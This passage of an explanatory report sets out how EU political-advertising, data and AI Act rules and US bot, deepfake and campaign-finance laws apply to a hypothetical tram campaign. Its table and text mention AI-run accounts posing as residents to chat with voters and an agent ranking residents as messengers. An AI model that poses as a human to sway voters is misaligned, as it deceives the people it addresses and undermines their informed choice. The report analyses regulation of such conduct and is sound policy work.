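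The EU's rules on political advertising are the most likely to apply to a campaign that pays its seeds. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, they have applied in full since October 10, 2025, and cover both local and national votes. Osborne Clarke (2025) explains that they apply to advertisements shown in the EU even if the sponsor is elsewhere. Each advertisement must carry a clear label and information about who paid for it. A campaign can use personal data to target people online only if it collected the data from them directly and they gave separate, explicit consent for political advertising, according to Pulse-Z.

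If the tram campaign paid Nora to post, her post would need a label. It is less clear whether the consent rule also covers the agent's choice of Nora, because the campaign would be using her data to pick a messenger, not to decide who sees the advertisement. These rules do not cover residents who share their own views unpaid. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU when the rules took effect, so campaigns there may now rely more on unpaid posts, which are harder to trace.

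### What US law requires

The United States has no general federal law on political bots or election deepfakes, but narrower rules cover some cases. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices, and federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence US elections.

A law California passed in 2018 prohibits using an automated account to deceive Californians about its artificial identity and about the content of a message in order to influence their vote. An account that clearly discloses that it is a bot complies. The law applies to platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors and to accounts that run almost entirely without human action, so it would not cover an agent that only tells a person whom to contact.

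More than half of US states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Some require a label, while others ban certain deceptive content shortly before a vote. In 2019, for example, Texas made it a crime to create a deceptive deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. These laws apply to deepfakes, so they don't cover a campaign that spreads false text or posts genuine videos through fake accounts.

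Free-speech protections also limit what laws can do, as does Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for most user posts. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. One would have required large platforms to block or label the deepfakes, which the judge found incompatible with Section 230. The other restricted people from distributing them, which the judge found violated the First Amendment.

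The table applies the EU and US rules to four things a tram campaign might do on a large platform.

| What the campaign does | Main EU rules | Main US rules |
|---|---|---|
| An agent ranks residents, and staff openly ask the top ones for help | Data protection law, especially for political opinions | No general federal rule |
| The campaign pays residents to post | Political advertising labels and records | Campaign finance rules, which vary by state for a local vote |
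| AI-run accounts pose as residents and chat with voters | AI Act disclosure; the platform's DSA duties | California's bot law, if it reaches Californians |
| The campaign posts a realistic fake video of the mayor | AI Act disclosure; the platform's DSA duties | Deepfake laws in some states |

The learned choice of seed users (first row) is the part these rules regulate least. This is reasonable when a campaign is open about what it does, since parties have long looked for well-connected supporters. The rules apply more clearly when a campaign pays for posts, hides that an account is automated or fabricates a video.

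Laws that punish operators work best when authorities can identify and reach them. In 2018, US prosecutors charged 13 Russians over the Internet Research Agency's campaign, but none of them has stood trial. When operators are abroad, duties on platforms are easier to enforce, because a regulator can fine Meta or X without knowing who ran the accounts.
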